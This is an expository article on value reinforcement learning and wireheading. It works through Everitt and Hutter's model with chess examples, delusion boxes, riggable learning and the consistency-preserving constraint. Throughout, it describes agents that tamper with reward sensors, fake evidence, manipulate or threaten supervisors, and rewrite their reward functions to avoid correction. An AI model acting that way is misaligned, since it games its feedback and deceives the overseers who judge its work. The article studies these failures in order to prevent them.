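# Value reinforcement learning: reward as evidence about utility

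## Why reward maximisers tamper, and the model used to study it

Value reinforcement learning (VRL) is a design for an artificial agent that treats its reward as evidence about what someone wants. Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed it in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* as a variant of reinforcement learning. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) from an outside evaluator, which may be a person or a computer program, and chooses its actions to make that number large. The method is easy to use because people only have to give more reward when they like the result and less when they do not. Everitt and Hutter were concerned that a sufficiently capable agent can get the reward without producing the result.

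This failure is usually called wireheading. An agent wireheads when it gains reward, or evidence of success, by interfering with the process that reports it instead of doing the task. The word comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes a rat in the experiment pushing a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. Rats wired this way stimulated themselves compulsively and passed up food.

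Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking, the general term for exploiting a flawed reward. In wireheading, the flaw lies in how the reward is measured. Other reward hacking arises because the reward was badly specified. Suppose that engineers want a robot to explore, and reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot will soon find that it gets the most reward by driving in circles. The reward is measured correctly, but the engineers specified the wrong thing. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking because it needs a different remedy. A better-specified reward helps with the circling robot, but not with an agent that controls how its reward is measured. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. One of their examples of reward hacking is a robotic gripper that placed itself between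 the camera and an object so that it appeared to hold the object, which is close to tampering with a sensor.

### The chess agent

In Everitt and Hutter's running example, an agent tasked with playing chess gets reward 1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A moderately capable agent will try to win. A more capable one will work out that it can alter its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1.

A reward maximiser can tamper without malice or even a concept of cheating, because it ranks its actions by expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent expects to win 70% of its games (for reward 1), draw 20% (for reward 0) and lose 10% (for reward -1). Its expected reward from playing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.6. If altering the sensor is certain to work, the expected reward from doing so is 1. If it works nine times in ten and leaves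 the agent with -1 the tenth time, the expected reward is still 0.8. Playing is better only for an agent that nearly always wins or often fails when it tries to alter the sensor.

Africa and Ting prove a version of this for an agent that acts over many steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields reward 1, while honest work yields on average at most some amount r_task below 1. An agent that tampers at every step therefore gets the maximum possible reward. Working honestly for even one step earns at least 1 - r_task less on average, and the agent cannot make up the difference later, however much it values future reward. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which exclude an overseer who notices the tampering and switches the agent off. Africa and Ting also found that two small language models inflated their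 own grades when those grades served as their reward, although whether trained systems in general pursue reward is a separate question.

An agent can also tamper with its reward without attacking the sensor. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* describes a hypothetical agent that receives reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough agent could threaten Bob, deceive him, or replace him with someone else.

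### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) formalises tampering using a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. The environment's output passes through a function d before it reaches the agent. At first d is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary move in the environment and a program for the box, so the agent can rewrite d with any action.

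Ring and Orseau then work out when a reward maximiser would use such a box. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that its world contains a box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, since the box can deliver reward 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 - P), where the second term assumes full reward in a world without a box. Tampering is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 - r̄). This threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to exceed the threshold, so a higher r̄ only delays tampering.

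Ring and Orseau put three other agents through the same test. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the box because the box can supply those observations. An agent that seeks to predict its observations uses it because the box can make them very predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use the box consistently, because the box overwrites its inputs and so hides the environment it is trying to learn about. Ring and Orseau comment that the tampering agent, from its own perspective, "is just doing its job". They offer their claims about all four agents as "statements" backed by "arguments", and do not claim full proofs.

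### Valuing states, and learning what to value

Knowledge-seeking is too special a motive for most tasks. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a way to give an agent an ordinary task without tempting it to tamper. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility, a number that expresses how good things are, from the state of that model. Everitt and Hutter call an agent with this kind of design a utility agent. For chess, its utility function would assign 1 to winning board positions and -1 to losing ones. Altering the sensor does not move any pieces, and an agent that models its own tampering correctly can predict this. Everitt and Hutter compare the case with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions and which a utility agent, unlike a reward maximiser,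 would choose not to enter.

Hibbard's argument goes a little further, because tampering does harm in his example. The environment has three hidden on-off variables that run through a fixed cycle, except that one of them flips at random on 1% of steps. The agent can observe two of the three, and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the random flips and estimate the third variable less accurately. This would lower its expected utility, so it doesn't tamper. Hibbard notes that he has shown this only for examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He adds that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe. The approach also depends on the model being right, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading.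 For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

A utility agent needs someone to write its utility function. Since the agent learns its model only after it is built, Hibbard has the designers write specifications that the agent then matches to structures in its model. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find John Smith and his health in its model, and it may fail if it finds no match. Everitt and Hutter consider having to specify the utility function the main drawback of utility agents, especially when the aim is vague, such as making humans happy, or when the agent's internal representation is as opaque as a neural network's. Heinisch thinks writing a utility function is safer than giving rewards but strictly harder, because any reward scheme can be rewritten as a utility function that returns the reward, whereas a proper utility function has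 to be known ahead of time.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that the agent should learn its utility function instead. This value learner starts out uncertain which utility function is right, and its designers specify only what counts as evidence. According to a forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent assesses an action by considering the possible future histories of its actions and observations. It weights each history by how probable the action would make it, and evaluates it using the beliefs about utility functions that it would hold if that history occurred. The post gives the example of a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Nobody needs to program the right destination in advance if the drone can learn it on the way.

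This rule still leaves room for tampering, even though it seems to combine the best of both designs. The agent's actions influence which evidence it will see, and that evidence determines which utility function it will use to judge the result. Everitt and Hutter point out that a value learner may therefore have an incentive to alter its sensory input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy. It would be falsifying its evidence about what the reward stands for, whereas a reward maximiser falsifies the reward itself. Their 2016 model is meant to make this problem precise enough to solve.

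### The 2016 model

The model has five ingredients, which follow one another in a fixed order.

The agent takes an action, a, which leads to a state of the world, s. The state includes the position on the chess board and the condition of the agent's own sensors. The principal, a judge in the chess example, is the person or program whose utility function the agent is meant to serve. This true utility function, u*, assigns a number to every state, and the agent does not know it. The principal looks at the state and issues the inner reward, ř = u*(s), which in the chess example is 1 if the agent has won, -1 if it has lost, and 0 otherwise.

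The agent never sees the judge's inner reward, ř, itself. It sees the observed reward, r = d_s(ř), where d_s is the delusion function. This function depends on the state s, so an action that interferes with the sensor changes the function by changing the state. If the sensor is intact, d_s is the identity and r equals ř. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, d_s returns 1 whatever the judge decided.

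The following table traces an honest win, an honest loss, and a game that the agent loses after altering its sensor.

| | Honest win | Honest loss | Loss with altered sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | plays and wins | plays and loses | fixes the sensor at 1 and loses |
| State s | won board, intact sensor | lost board, intact sensor | lost board, sensor fixed at 1 |
| Inner reward ř = u*(s) | 1 | -1 | -1 |
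| Delusion function d_s | identity | identity | always returns 1 |
| Observed reward r = d_s(ř) | 1 | -1 | 1 |

The judge gives both lost games the same verdict, and they differ only in what the sensor does with it. A reward maximiser maximises only the value in the bottom row, where a loss with an altered sensor is as good as a win.

This model is simpler than Ring and Orseau's delusion box in that the 2016 delusion function changes only the reward, while their box can falsify everything the agent observes. The agent has no separate, possibly false, view of the board, and it takes the state as given when it learns from a reward. The judge is also right by definition, because the inner reward is the true utility of the state, so any distortion happens between the judge and the agent.

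### What the agent believes

Everitt and Hutter represent the agent's beliefs with two probability distributions, B and C. B describes what the agent expects to happen. B(s | a) is the probability of state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in state s. Any reinforcement learner that plans with a model of its world has something like B. C assigns a probability to each candidate for the true utility function. It therefore implies how likely each reward would be in a given state if the reward reported the true utility.

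C changes by Bayesian updating as evidence comes in. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence. Its posterior, the probability afterwards, is the prior multiplied by the probability the hypothesis gave to the evidence, rescaled so that all the posteriors sum to 1. Everitt and Hutter's worked example has two candidate utility functions. Both assign 0 to a neutral board, but on a lost board u₁ assigns -1 and u₂ assigns 1, so u₂ ranks losing above a neutral board. The priors are 2/3 for u₁, the true utility function, and 1/3 for u₂.

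Suppose that the sensor is intact and the agent loses, so it observes a reward of -1. The candidate u₁ gave this reward probability 1 and u₂ gave it probability 0, so the posterior of u₁ is 1. A reward of 0 on a neutral board would have left the posteriors at 2/3 and 1/3, because both candidates predicted it. The agent can also average over its uncertainty before any reward arrives. The expected utility of a lost board is 2/3 × (-1) + 1/3 × 1 = -1/3, which is worse than the 0 of a neutral board, so on its prior beliefs the agent should avoid losing.

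B and C should agree about rewards when the sensor is intact, and Everitt and Hutter assume that they do. They can differ when the sensor has been altered. On a lost board where the agent has set the sensor to always read 1, an agent that understands this change is certain it will observe 1, so B gives that reward probability 1. C gives it only 1/3, the prior of the one candidate under which a loss is worth 1. The constraint meant to stop wireheading compares these two probabilities. How the agent should learn from a reward that may be false is a separate question, and the plain updating rule doesn't protect against false rewards.

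Everitt and Hutter restrict the model to a single action followed by a single reward. The agent's posterior matters only for how it evaluates the outcome of that action, because there is no second game in which to use what it has learned. The judge also has no later chance to discover that the sensor was altered.

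## Learning a utility function from reward

### The update and the value function

A VRL agent learns by ruling out candidate utility functions that do not match the reward it observes. Everitt and Hutter express this with a likelihood, the probability of observing reward r in state s if u is the true utility function:

C(r | s, u) = 1 if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise.

The likelihood is either 0 or 1 because the principal reports the exact utility of the state. It is the likelihood of the inner reward ř, which the agent never sees, so Everitt and Hutter substitute the observed reward r. They justify this only later, by arguing that an agent under their constraint has no reason to make r and ř differ.

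Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

Here C(u) is the candidate's prior, and C(r | s) is the combined prior of all the candidates that assign r to s. If a candidate assigns a different number to s, its probability drops to 0, and the probabilities of the remaining candidates keep their proportions. For example, if three candidates have priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the reward rules out the one with 1/2, the other two each rise to 1/2. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the agent learns nothing about the true utility function from merely reaching a state. For example, an agent that sees a lost board has no evidence about whether losing is good or bad until it also receives a reward.

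The agent has to choose its action before it sees the reward, so it considers every state and reward that might follow. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s),

where the sum runs over all states s, rewards r and candidates u. The two B factors are the agent's predictions of the state and of the observed reward, and they take any tampering into account. C(u | s, r) is the belief in u that the agent would hold after observing r in s, and u(s) is how good s is according to u. So V(a) is how good the agent expects the outcome to be, judged by what it will believe once the reward has arrived.

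A utility agent's formula is shorter, Σ B(s | a) × u(s), because its utility function is fixed and doesn't depend on the reward. The VRL formula includes the reward because the reward affects how much weight each utility function gets. An agent could instead judge future states by its current beliefs about the utility function, but that causes other problems over many steps. The unconstrained VRL agent, or U-VRL, as Everitt and Hutter call it, picks the action with the highest V(a) from all available actions.

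### Why the agent still maximises reward

The U-VRL agent seems to want something different from a reward maximiser, since the last factor in its formula is a utility. Everitt and Hutter prove that the two agents want the same thing. Take one state s and one reward r, and look at the part of the sum that involves u:

Σ C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over u.

This is the average utility of s under the posterior. Every candidate with u(s) ≠ r has a posterior of 0 and adds nothing. Every candidate that survives assigns s exactly r. An average of numbers that all equal r is r, whatever the weights. Putting r back into the full formula gives

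V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r,

which is the expected reward.

The surviving candidate utility functions may disagree about every other state, but they agree about the one the agent is evaluating, which is the state in which it received the reward. Treating reward as evidence therefore changes nothing by itself. The agent takes a reward of 1 as proof that the state is worth 1, so it seeks rewards of 1 by any available means, including tampering with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter regard the U-VRL agent as no better than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent at avoiding wireheading, and they define it mainly to add a constraint to it.

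The proof relies on the unstated condition in Everitt and Hutter's paper that, for every reward the agent expects to see, at least one candidate utility function with a positive prior fits it. Otherwise C(r | s) is 0, and computing the posterior requires dividing by 0. A large and varied set of candidates will usually meet the condition, but a set of two may not.

### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter show the problem using the two candidate utility functions from the chess example above, u₁ (the true one, with prior 2/3) and u₂ (with prior 1/3). The two differ only in whether a lost board is worth -1 or 1. Each action combines a move with a sensor setting, and the agent controls both with certainty.

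| Action | Reward the agent predicts | Belief afterwards | V(a) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral move, sensor intact | 0 | 2/3 for u₁, 1/3 for u₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | -1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | certain of u₁ after -1, certain of u₂ after 1 | -1/3 | -1 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | certain of u₂ | 1 | -1 |

Losing with an intact sensor has an expected utility of -1/3, the same as the expected utility of a lost board under the agent's prior beliefs. The agent will learn from the reward which candidate utility function is right, but on average this does not change the utility it expects from a lost board.

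If the agent loses with the sensor fixed at 1, the only possible reward is 1. The posterior of u₂ is (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1, and the posterior of u₁ is 0. The value of the action is 0 × (-1) + 1 × 1 = 1. This is higher than the value of the neutral move, so the agent loses on purpose and becomes convinced that the judge wanted it to lose. The board is the same in both lost games, so the 4/3 difference in value comes entirely from the sensor.

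A better prior would not help. Suppose the designers are almost sure of u₁ and give u₂ a prior of 1/1000. Losing with an intact sensor is now worth -0.998, but losing with the sensor fixed at 1 is still worth 1, because u₂ is the only candidate that fits the reward. To prevent this, the designers would have to give u₂ a prior of exactly 0, but then the agent could never learn that u₂ was right.

The example also breaks the unstated condition. Everitt and Hutter give the neutral move a value of 0 whatever the agent does to its sensor. With the sensor fixed at 1, however, the agent would observe 1 on a board to which both candidates assign 0, so the posterior is undefined. The value of 0 is still defensible, since any mixture of u₁ and u₂ assigns 0 to a neutral board, but it no longer equals the expected reward, which is 1. A reward maximiser with its sensor fixed at 1 would have no preference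 between boards, whereas this agent would prefer the lost board, because that is the only board where a candidate fits the false reward.

In slides from June 2016, Everitt and Hutter use a cruder example, in which the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to people preferring cake and 1/2 to people preferring death. Baking a cake and killing someone are each worth 1/2. Killing someone and fixing the reward at 1 is worth 1, so the agent does that and concludes that death was the right choice. The agent does not favor killing itself, since baking a cake and fixing the reward would also be worth 1, but the example does not include that action.

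### Steering the evidence

The U-VRL agent tampers with its sensor because the false reward will make it believe that a lost board position is good. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading. They saw the same weakness in Dewey's value learner, which also steers the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

Direct wireheading occurs when the utility function itself favours an altered sensor. For example, a utility function that equals the observed reward reaches its maximum whenever the sensor is stuck at 1. An agent with this utility function tampers with the sensor without changing any of its beliefs.

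Designers can prevent direct wireheading by allowing only candidate utility functions that ignore the sensor's condition and depend on the rest of the state, such as the position of the pieces. Both candidates in the chess example already meet this requirement, but the agent still tampers because of how it learns. Restricting the candidates in this way doesn't change how it learns.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later used the term "feedback tampering" for this problem, in which an agent influences how its reward function is trained or updated. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out that it can write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. In another, an agent that is supposed to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds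 changes its reward function and avoids having it corrected.

### The fault in the likelihood

The U-VRL agent's predictions in B already account for its tampering with the sensor, so it could work out that the reward will carry no information. But the likelihood C does not use this knowledge. It treats every observed reward as the exact utility of the state, even when the sensor would have returned the same number for any utility function. If u₁ is true, the lost board will still produce a reward of 1, yet C(1 | s, u₁) is 0 because u₁ assigns that board -1.

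Suppose the likelihood were instead 1 whenever d_s(u(s)) = r, so that it accounted for how the sensor changes the verdict. With the sensor fixed at 1, both candidates would fit a reward of 1 equally well. The posteriors would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing would be worth -1/3 whether or not the agent had altered the sensor. The neutral move would be better, and the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

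This repair requires the agent to know the delusion function of each state, which designers may be unable to specify. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that agents that model corruption explicitly can still fail badly when they cannot identify which states are corrupt.

### Learning from actions and advice

One might hope to avoid the problem by learning from something richer than a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the principal's utility function from the principal's actions. In one version of apprenticeship learning, the agent asks the principal what to do, perhaps with a penalty for asking, and learns from the answer. Everitt and Hutter fit both methods into their model by letting r stand for any evidence about what the principal values. For inverse reinforcement learning, C(r | s,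 u) becomes the probability that a principal with utility function u would take action r in state s. For apprenticeship learning, it becomes the probability that such a principal would recommend r.

Since an action is not a number, V(a) can no longer equal expected reward, and the proof does not carry over as it stands. However, the agent can still have an incentive to fake evidence. Suppose that the principal is playing a separate game of chess, and would lose it on purpose nine times in ten if u₂ were true but only once in ten if u₁ were true. The agent loses its own game and alters its camera feed to show the principal losing on purpose. If it updates as though the feed were genuine, the posterior of u₂ is (1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 9/11, and the agent's own lost board is worth 9/11 - 2/11 = 7/11. With an honest camera, losing would be worth -1/3 on average. One faked observation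 is less decisive than a faked reward because the likelihoods are no longer 0 or 1, but it still makes losing better than a neutral board.

Everitt and Hutter offer no separate theorem for these methods, but they see the same risk in any value learning based on a control signal. Human behaviour can also mislead an agent that has not tampered with anything. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent watches a supervisor who knows the true reward function, and it may systematically misread one of the supervisor's actions.

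*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes two hypothetical cases of manipulation. In the first, an AI that runs a city's water, traffic and public funding learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself, and soon approves all of its own actions. In the second, a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". The supervisor really does give that answer, but would have given it regardless of what they wanted.

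Everitt and Hutter note in the 2018 report that a more intelligent reward predictor, the component that turns the supervisor's answers into an estimate of the true reward function, would not be misled, because it would recognise that only one answer was plausible. This is the same fix as for the chess agent. If the likelihood gives "paperclips" nearly the same probability under every hypothesis about the supervisor's wishes, the answer barely changes the posterior, and the robot has no reason to ask.

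An agent can steer what it learns even when every answer is genuine and no question is leading. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the first parent says. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother.

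Their formula for the value of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, has the same structure as V(a):

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h),

where the sum runs over histories h of actions and observations and over reward functions R. The history takes the place of the state and the reward together. As in VRL, the agent evaluates what happened by the standard it will have learned by then.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expectation of the reward function it will learn. The U-VRL agent's learning is riggable by this definition. If the agent loses with an intact sensor, the expected posterior of u₂ is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, the same as the prior. If it fixes the sensor at 1, the expected posterior is 1.

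Rigging can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 - 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy accept such a loss. A relabelling changes which reward functions the evidence points to but keeps the structure of the process, so a riggable process may not produce the loss without being relabelled.

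They also tried the example on a small grid, with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, and a parent on either side. Each turn reduced the score by 0.1. They compared an ordinary learner with a second agent, for which the right career was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the second agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary learner went to the mother first, even though it could already predict her answer, and scored 9.5.

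When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner did not ask. Before asking, it treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it valued heading for the money at 4.9. By the mother's standard it scored -0.1, while the comparison agent collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9. The researchers wrote the learning rule into these agents by hand, so the runs illustrate the theory but are not evidence that trained systems develop such behavior on their own.

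An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the average is unchanged. But after the swap, the agent gets its reward by losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the swap.

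## The consistency-preserving constraint

Everitt and Hutter keep the U-VRL agent's flawed likelihood and restrict its actions instead. Tampering usually makes the agent's two belief distributions disagree, because B predicts what the sensor will show and C predicts what the judge will decide. The constraint bars the agent from any action it expects to make them disagree. Nobody has to work out in advance which of the agent's movements might alter its sensors, a task Everitt and Hutter consider very hard to get right.

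### Which actions the agent may take

The constraint depends on the assumption that B and C agree when the sensor is intact. Formally, in every state s where the delusion function is the identity,

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

In the chess example, the probability the agent assigns to observing a reward of 1 on a given board must equal the probability it assigns to the judge counting that board as a win. Everitt and Hutter call this consistency. Designers have to build it into the agent's beliefs, which is a separate problem.

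An action is consistency-preserving (CP) if the same equation holds in every state s the action might lead to, meaning every s with B(s | a) > 0. This includes states where the sensor is not intact. The CP-VRL agent takes the CP action with the highest V(a). Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one CP action exists, since otherwise the agent would have no action to choose.

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 is not a CP action, because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 on that board and C does not. It would be CP only if C did too, which would require all the prior probability to be on candidates that score a lost board as a win.

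Ideally, Everitt and Hutter would let the agent take only actions that it believes will leave the sensor intact. That rule is hard to enforce if designers cannot find the part of the agent's model that represents the sensor's condition. The CP condition needs only probabilities, which designers can get by querying B and C. It is also weaker. By the consistency assumption, any action that is certain to leave the sensor intact is CP, but some actions that alter the sensor are CP too.

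The condition is very strict in another respect. Suppose a chess move carries a one-in-a-million risk of jolting the sensor so that it sticks at 1 in a position that might be lost. If B includes this risk, the move is not CP, however good it is otherwise. An agent with a realistic model of its own hardware might see some such risk in every action, even in doing nothing, and would then have no CP action.

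### Why the constraint removes the incentive

When the agent takes a CP action, it cannot expect its belief about the true utility function to move in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter call an action with this property expected ethics preserving (EEP). Formally, for every candidate u and every state s that the action might lead to,

C(u) = Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r), summed over r.

The left side is the present belief in u, and the right side is the average of the beliefs that the agent might hold after seeing its reward. To prove that every CP action is EEP, replace the posterior on the right using Bayes' rule:

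Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

Since the action is CP, B(r | s) cancels with C(r | s), which leaves C(u) × Σ C(r | s, u). For any single candidate, the likelihoods of all rewards sum to 1, so the result is C(u). Rewards with probability 0 under C drop out of the sum because they also have probability 0 under B. A CP action therefore never leads to the division by zero that can leave the U-VRL agent without a posterior.

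Everitt and Hutter use a fridge to explain the EEP condition. Deciding to look inside the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk there should. Tampering is like looking inside the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. The condition still allows the agent to learn from its reward, as it does when it loses with an intact sensor.

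Everitt and Hutter prove only that CP actions are EEP, but the converse follows from their definitions. Each candidate u assigns exactly one reward r to a given state s, and any other reward reduces u's probability to zero. The EEP equation for u therefore reduces to C(u) = B(r | s) × C(u) / C(r | s). If u has a positive prior, this holds only if B(r | s) = C(r | s), so every EEP action in VRL is also CP.

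The main theorem needs one more step. In the full formula for V(a), the sum over rewards is Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r), which equals C(u) for any CP action. Substituting this gives

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. Among the actions available to it, the agent prefers those that lead to good states, judged by its current beliefs rather than by what a reward might make it believe later. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the CP-VRL agent avoids wireheading "in the same sense" as a utility agent does. The comparison holds because the formula is that of a utility agent whose utility function is the average of all the candidates. The agent also shares a weakness of utility agents, because a candidate that assigns utility to the signal itself would still give the agent a reason to tamper.

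Everitt and Hutter reject the option of dropping the constraint and building an agent that simply maximises this shorter formula, because it would cause problems over many steps. If the agent used the prior C(u) at every step, it would never learn anything. If it updated C between steps, its goal would change each time, giving it a reason to stop its later selves from learning. Acting on the current objective without changing it is nevertheless a long-standing idea, and *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) develops it into a practical training method.

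### Conservation of expected ethics

The EEP condition is a version of a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). Armstrong worried that an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could, for example, time a question for when people are tired.

In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that cake is good and that death is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it does not ask, its beliefs stay at 1/2 each, and three deaths are worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. So it causes three deaths without asking.

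A Bayesian agent cannot be in this position about ordinary facts. Its present probability for a hypothesis must equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is, so an agent that is sure the evidence will convince it should already be convinced. Armstrong required the same of beliefs about values. Whatever action the agent considers, the expected later probability that a utility function is correct must equal the present probability. He called this conservation of expected ethics. The agent in the example violates it, because asking would raise the expected probability of cake from 1/2 to 1. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's later forum post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), pointed out that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had described roughly the same principle in 2008 as "Weak Desire Reflection".

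Armstrong had already found in 2015 that conservation of expected ethics is too weak when values are tied to facts. Suppose an agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is the easy option before it acts. If it asks nothing about its values, it will make three of the easy option, which has a 1/2 chance of being right, so it expects 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the hard option is right, it would make one of that, worth 1, so it would rather not hear this. But hearing it would not change the probability that either option is right, since each is as likely to be hard as easy. Conservation of expected ethics therefore holds, even though the agent avoids learning something about its values.

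To close this gap, Armstrong required the equality to hold conditional on any fact, such as cake being easy. He did not know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and he thought it might be too strong to be useful.

The EEP condition falls between Armstrong's two versions because it has to hold in each state separately. If the state includes which option is easy, the source's statement lowers the probability of cake to 0 in every state where cake is easy and raises it to 1 in every state where cake is hard. Neither equals 1/2, so the condition fails. The condition does not cover facts that the state leaves out.

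### What an action gains by tampering

The theorem shows that CP actions gain nothing from tampering, but not how much other actions gain. Everitt and Hutter do not state this amount, but it can be derived exactly from their definitions.

Let W(a) be the value of an action by the shorter formula, Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s). For a given state, Σ C(u) × u(s) is the average utility of that state under the prior. Grouping the candidates by the reward they assign to the state turns this into Σ C(r | s) × r, the reward the agent would expect from an honest sensor. V(a), as in the proof for the U-VRL agent, is the reward the agent expects to observe. Subtracting one from the other gives

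V(a) - W(a) = Σ B(s | a) × [Σ B(r | s) × r - Σ C(r | s) × r],

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner sums over rewards. The gain from tampering is the reward the agent expects to see, minus the reward it would expect from an honest sensor in the same states. For losing with the sensor fixed at 1, this is 1 - (-1/3) = 4/3, the difference between the two lost games in the earlier example. Fixing the sensor at -1 would gain -1 - (-1/3) = -2/3, so a reward maximiser would avoid it.

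The formula applies only when every reward with positive probability under B also has positive probability under C, so it does not apply to the neutral move with the sensor fixed at 1.

For a CP action, the two expected rewards are equal in every state, so the gain is 0. This proves the theorem a second time. It also shows that the CP-VRL agent is still a reward maximiser, with a restricted set of actions. It has no aversion to tampering. If a flaw in the constraint allowed an action with a large gain, the agent would pick that action for the same reason that the U-VRL agent does.

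Everitt and Hutter leave open how much their results depend on B and C matching exactly. The formula shows that small errors in the agent's beliefs create only small incentives to tamper. If, in every state, B and C would match after a share ε of the probability moved from some rewards to others, the gain from tampering is at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards from -1 to 1 and an ε of 1%, the gain is at most 0.02. In the chess example, a mismatch raises the value of a lost board most when B shifts probability from -1 to 1. Losing would then be worth -1/3 + 2ε, which beats the neutral move only if ε is greater than 1/6.

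### The chess example recomputed

Everitt and Hutter apply the constraint to the chess example with the same priors, 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂. They consider tampering that fixes the sensor at 0 and tampering that swaps 1 and -1 but leaves 0 unchanged. They state that both are CP whether the agent makes the neutral move or loses, because both preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for u₁ and for u₂. They conclude that losing is worth -1/3 with any of these sensors, so the agent will not lose on purpose.

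Checking this requires B for an altered sensor, which the example does not give. An appendix to the paper describes a natural way to construct it, in which the agent uses C to predict the judge's verdict and then applies the change it knows the sensor will make. The table lists the resulting probabilities for rewards of -1, 0 and 1, in that order.

| Action | C (honest sensor) | B (what the agent will see) | CP? | V(a) |
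|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral move, intact | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0 |
| Neutral move, stuck at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0 |
| Neutral move, swapped | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | yes | 0 |
| Lose, intact | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | yes | -1/3 |
| Lose, stuck at 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | no | undefined |
| Lose, swapped | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | no | 1/3 |

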